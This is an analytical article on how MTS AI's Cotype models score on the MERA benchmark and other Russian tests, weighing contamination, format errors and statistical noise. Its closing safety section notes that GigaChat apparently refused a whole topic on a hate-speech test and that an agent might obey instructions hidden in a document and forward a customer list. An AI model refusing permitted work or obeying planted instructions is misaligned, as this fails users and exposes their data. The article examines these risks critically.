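In the first version of MERA, the organisers kept the test answers secret for every task that counted towards the total score and published them only for the four ethics tasks. They have since added two new tasks to the total and moved four older ones, including ruMMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, to a group of "open tasks" that no longer count. The rules forbid training on any of the test data.

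Developers usually run the test themselves and upload their model's answers, which a program scores. The result stays private until the developer asks to publish it, and an expert then checks the log files. A developer can therefore test several versions and publish only the best. MTS AI submitted Cotype (preview), and Sber's GigaChat team submitted its own model, while the MERA team tested GPT-4o.

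MERA fixes the wording of the tasks, but submitters can add a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the task. MTS AI wrote its own for Cotype. The wording differs from the prompt MERA used for GPT-4o, but both are instructions to give only the answer.

Most of the MERA paper's authors worked at SaluteDevices, a company connected with Sber, which competes with MTS AI. Automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism, but the choice of tasks can still favour some models. MWS AI has since helped Sber and ITMO University build SWE-MERA, a coding test in the suite, according to MERA's *Find a benchmark*.

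### What a place on the leaderboard means

In 2024, MTS AI said that Cotype ranked first among language models on MERA, behind only humans. The competing models were weaker then, and the ranking was probably based on an older set of tasks. An early MERA entry for a model called MTS AI Chat Medium has no results for the two newer tasks. That model averaged 0.536 on the 17 tasks that originally counted toward the score, but it isn't clear whether it was the one that ranked first.

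That average isn't directly comparable with Cotype (preview)'s 0.633. On the 13 tasks that count in both versions, the older model averages 0.544 and Cotype (preview) 0.644. If MERA kept the questions the same, this is a large improvement. Old entries can also lose their rank. MERA's *Google's UMT5 Base* (2024), from that January, now has a notice instead of a rank because the model was never tested on the newer tasks.

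| Model | Submitted | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.707 | 15th in April 2026 |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | March 2025 | 0.649 | 9th in May 2025, 38th in May 2026 |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 0.642 | 26th in March 2026 |
| Cotype (preview) | December 2024 | 0.633 | 43rd in May 2026 |
| T-pro 1.0 | – | 0.629 | – |

The T-pro score comes from T-Tech's model card and the others from the leaderboard. MERA's *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025) listed the model in 9th place at first and in 38th a year later, with exactly the same score. GPT-4o was 26th in March 2026 with a lower score than GigaChat 2 Pro, so GigaChat 2 Pro must have been 25th or higher then. At least 13 models overtook it within the next three months. A model's place is only informative with a date, and its score is a better guide to the model itself.

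When it released Cotype Pro 2, MTS AI claimed more narrowly that the model was among the top five Russian models on MERA. MTS AI didn't say that Cotype (preview) was an early version of Pro 2, though Pro 2 followed within months. The entry describes an experimental model for companies that wasn't yet widely available. MTS AI ran it with a context window of 32,768 tokens, a quarter of Pro 2's maximum, but a developer may test a model with a smaller window than it allows.

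Even the scores are not accurate to three decimal places, because a model can lose points for the format of its answers. The clearest example is ruCodeEval, a programming task. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters solved 6% of its problems on the first attempt, against 43% for T-pro, T-Tech's adaptation of a Qwen 2.5 model. On another programming test, ruMBPP, Qwen was slightly ahead, with 0.825 against 0.805. Qwen can evidently write code, so it probably failed ruCodeEval mostly on format. That one task accounts for over 60% of T-pro's lead over Qwen on MERA.

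MERA's *GPT-5.2* (2025) contains a similarly odd result. The model solved 98% of the MathLogicQA reasoning problems but under 5% of the ruCodeEval problems on the first attempt. With GPT-4o's coding results, its total score would have been about 0.74. The total scores of the four older models in the table are within 0.02 of each other, so their order means very little.

### Cotype and GPT-4o, task by task

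Cotype (preview) and GPT-4o have similar total scores, but their scores on individual tasks differ. The GPT-4o figures come from MERA's *GPT4o* (2024). Where a task has several measures, the table shows the first.

| Task | What the model does | Cotype (preview) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiQ | combines facts from several texts | 0.644 | 0.572 |
| MathLogicQA | solves maths and logic problems | 0.705 | 0.528 |
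| ruModAr | does arithmetic with changed rules | 0.898 | 0.729 |
| RWSD | works out what a pronoun refers to | 0.646 | 0.496 |
| USE | answers questions from the Russian school-leaving exam | 0.362 | 0.457 |
| MaMuRAMu | answers knowledge questions in 57 subjects | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| CheGeKa | answers quiz-show questions | 0.202 | 0.553 |
| ruCodeEval | writes short Python functions | 0.219 | 0.529 |

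Quiz knowledge and code decide the comparison. Without CheGeKa and ruCodeEval, Cotype would average 0.694 on the remaining 13 tasks and GPT-4o 0.654.

The quiz result is probably a real weakness. CheGeKa questions depend on obscure facts and wordplay, and a model has to answer from memory. GigaChat 2 Pro, from a family that Sber trained from scratch with Russian in mind, scored only 0.296, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.624.

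The coding gap is harder to interpret, given how other models fared on ruCodeEval. MTS AI seems to have known about the format problem, because its system prompt tells Cotype to continue the given function without repeating its name and to start the code on a new line. Cotype still did poorly, and without its outputs, outsiders can't tell how many answers were wrong and how many were only in the wrong format.

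MultiQ is the most relevant task here for a company that wants to search its own documents, while CheGeKa matters less. As in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the facts are in the text and the model has to connect them. Cotype (preview) still ranked 9th on MultiQ in May 2026, when it ranked 43rd overall, and its score of 0.644 is close to GPT-5.2's 0.659. But MultiQ supplies the right texts, and a real RAG system may fail to find them.

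MERA is less useful for judging business letters or summaries, because most of its tasks have one correct answer. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLLUX, a test of open-ended writing in Russian with detailed criteria for each type of task. The paper's main comparison includes GPT-4o, GigaChat and T-pro, but not Cotype.

### The gap between ruMMLU and MaMuRAMu

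On ruMMLU, whose answers are public, Cotype (preview) scored 0.903 and GPT-4o scored 0.792. GPT-4o was ahead on MaMuRAMu, which covers the same 57 subjects and counts towards the total score. One possible reason for the reversal is that Cotype had seen some of the ruMMLU questions in training.

| Model | ruMMLU, all | MaMuRAMu, all | ruMMLU, global facts | MaMuRAMu, global facts | ruMMLU, virology | MaMuRAMu, virology |
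|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotype (preview) | 0.903 | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.575 | 0.753 | 0.921 |
| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.874 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.554 | 0.941 |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.550 | 0.492 | 0.584 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.584 | 0.950 |

Cotype scored lower on MaMuRAMu than on ruMMLU, while the other three models scored higher. On ruMMLU, Cotype beat GPT-5.2, which was submitted a year later and is well ahead of it on MaMuRAMu. The difference is largest in subjects such as global facts, where Cotype's score drops by almost 0.3 and the other models' scores change little.

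Cotype's most suspicious score is in virology, where it answered 75.3% of the ruMMLU questions correctly. GPT-5.2 answers only 58% of those questions correctly but 95% of the virology questions in MaMuRAMu, and the other two models show the same pattern, so many of the ruMMLU questions are probably faulty or ambiguous. Knowing more virology doesn't help a model match a wrong answer key, so Cotype may have seen the key.

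Cotype's results on the two tests may differ for innocent reasons. Its system prompt might have suited ruMMLU better, but both tests are multiple-choice, so a good prompt should have helped with both. The tests also contain different questions, and those in one may have been easier for Cotype. Its lead in mathematics on ruMMLU is partly real, since it also beat GPT-4o on MathLogicQA, whose answers are hidden.

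Exposure to the test seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap, but the scores can't prove it. Exposure wouldn't mean that MTS AI cheated, because the original English questions are public and the developer of a base model could have included them, or close copies, in its training data without MTS AI knowing. Outsiders can't check, because MTS AI left the fields for training method and training data blank in its submission.

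The total of 0.633 is unaffected because ruMMLU doesn't count toward it. The MaMuRAMu score is the safer measure of general knowledge. Cotype scores 0.827 on that benchmark, almost the same as the 0.824 that T-Tech reports for Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

### Cotype Nano on ru-llm-arena

MTSAIR tested Cotype Nano on ru-llm-arena, where a score of 50 means the judge model rated its answers as good as the reference model's. In an edit titled *Update README.md*, AlanRobotics changed Nano's score on the model card from 29.4 to 31.2 without giving a reason. The card's 95% intervals for the two scores overlap, so both could easily come from separate runs of the same model.

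Either figure puts Nano well ahead of the next model on the card, storm-7b, which scored 20.62. That is impressive if storm-7b has 7 billion parameters, as its name suggests, since that is more than four times as many as Nano has. Two other models, neural-chat-7b and a 1-billion-parameter Russian adaptation of Llama, each scored 19.04.

Answer length can't explain all of Nano's lead, although judge models often prefer longer answers. Nano's answers averaged 567 tokens, compared with 419 for storm-7b and 927 and 959 for the other two models.

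The card lists Nano's score as a "local measurement", meaning the developers ran the test themselves. The other scores may come from an earlier public run, in which case a different version of the judge could have affected the comparison. Nano's score also may not apply to the 4-bit version, so a company that plans to run this compressed model on phones or laptops should test it on its own texts.

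The ranking depends heavily on the kind of test. In T-Tech's results on a similar test, Arena-Hard-Ru, T-pro scored 90.17 and GPT-4o 84.87, while GPT-4o is slightly ahead on MERA. The judge on Arena-Hard-Ru gives higher scores to clear, natural answers in Russian, which fine-tuning can improve.

### The company's tests of Pro 2 and Pro 3

For Cotype Pro 2, MTS AI built a test of the structured answers that AI agents need to give to other programs. Pro 2 solved 94% of the tasks and GPT-4o 93%. MTS AI didn't publish the number of tasks.

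If there were 100, the difference is a single task. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 100 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 100) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The true difference could then easily be five points in either direction. It would take roughly 4,700 tasks to distinguish a one-point lead from chance at the usual 95% level.

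Both models presumably did the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because only the tasks where one succeeded and the other failed matter. But if their results differed on five tasks out of 100, Pro 2 would have succeeded on three of those and GPT-4o on two, which is still no evidence that Pro 2 is better. The result does suggest that Pro 2 was about as good as GPT-4o on this narrow skill, provided that MTS AI chose the tasks fairly and didn't tune Pro 2 on similar ones.

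MTS AI also compared Pro 2 with its predecessor. The score rose from 81% to 86% for information retrieval and from 79% to 85% for summarising, so Pro 2 made about a quarter fewer errors in both, which an office would probably notice. Idea generation improved more, from 44% to 57%, but such tasks have no single correct answer and MTS AI didn't say who graded them. Classification stayed at 87%.

The claim of "50% more accurate results" on texts of up to 128,000 tokens is less useful, because it could mean that accuracy rose from 40% to 60% or that the number of errors halved. The earlier Pro also had a context window of only 32,000 tokens, so it couldn't process the longest texts.

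CNews reported that MWS AI assessed Cotype Pro 3 and Light 3 as agents when it launched them in July 2026. Since September, a new text leaderboard from MERA (2026) has provided a neutral way to compare them with other models. MERA launched it because the strongest models had reached or passed the human level on several of the old tasks and were scoring close to one another. All 12 new tests use private questions, and three cover skills that agents need: following several instructions at once, producing structured output, and choosing and calling the right tool.

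MERA evaluates every model on the new leaderboard with the same protocol and doesn't adapt prompts to individual models. Within each category it uses a geometric mean, which penalizes very low scores more than a plain average does. A model with 0.9 on one test and 0.1 on another would get 0.3 instead of 0.5. Cotype (preview) had uneven results, so this method would have lowered its score more than that of a model with the same average and no very low scores.

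The new leaderboard tests the model alone, without extra programs that plan or check its work. A good score for Pro 3 would therefore not guarantee that the office agent Cowork performs well, and Cowork might also do better than the model alone. MERA's *The AI Alliance has launched an open leaderboard* (2026) introduced a separate ranking for long reasoning in July. One of its four problem sets, MMReD, requires a model to track characters as they move between rooms for up to 128 steps, and missing one move can make the answer wrong. An agent needs similar attention on a long office task.

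### Image tests

MWS AI gave no test scores when it announced Cotype VL, but it has released its own test for vision language models, MWS Vision Bench. The test has 800 images and 2,580 tasks based on Russian office work, such as reading handwriting, finding a value in a spreadsheet or answering a question about a diagram. Half of the images are public, and the company keeps the other half for the final test.

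Three foreign models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small version of GPT-4.1, had the best results when the test was released. The test came out before Cotype VL, so these results don't show whether VL would have done worse. MWS AI published a ranking led by other companies' models, which counts in the test's favor.

A high score for VL on this test would need some care to interpret, because the company trained VL on the same kinds of material and also holds the hidden half of the test. MERA's newer tasks for images, audio and video would be a more neutral measure.

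### Safety

Two of MERA's ethics tasks give some information about safety. In ruHHH, the model chooses the more honest, helpful or harmless of two answers, and in ruHateSpeech it chooses the more appropriate reply to a hostile remark about a group of people.

| Model | ruHHH (178 questions) | ruHateSpeech (265 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| MTS AI Chat Medium | 0.781 | 0.736 |
| Cotype (preview) | 0.848 | 0.838 |
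| GPT-4o | 0.815 | 0.860 |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | 0.837 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 0.906 |

Cotype (preview) did better than the older MTS AI model and about as well as GPT-4o. Its differences from GPT-4o could be due to chance because there were so few questions. The scores for particular groups are even less reliable. For example, Cotype's 0.857 for remarks about migrants is consistent with six correct answers out of seven.

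GigaChat's low score on ruHateSpeech is probably due more to refusals than to bad judgement. It scored 0 on remarks about LGBT people, where guessing would get about half right, so the service may have blocked the topic. A model can therefore score low on this task because it is cautious, not only because it is hostile.

Both tasks test whether a model recognises the better answer. They don't test whether it would refuse to help write a fraudulent letter, or whether it would reveal personal data from a document store. An agent might also obey instructions hidden in a document, such as an order to forward a customer list. There is no known public evaluation of Cotype on these risks. They matter more for Pro 3 than for the earlier models, because an agent can act on a bad instruction before anyone reads its answer.
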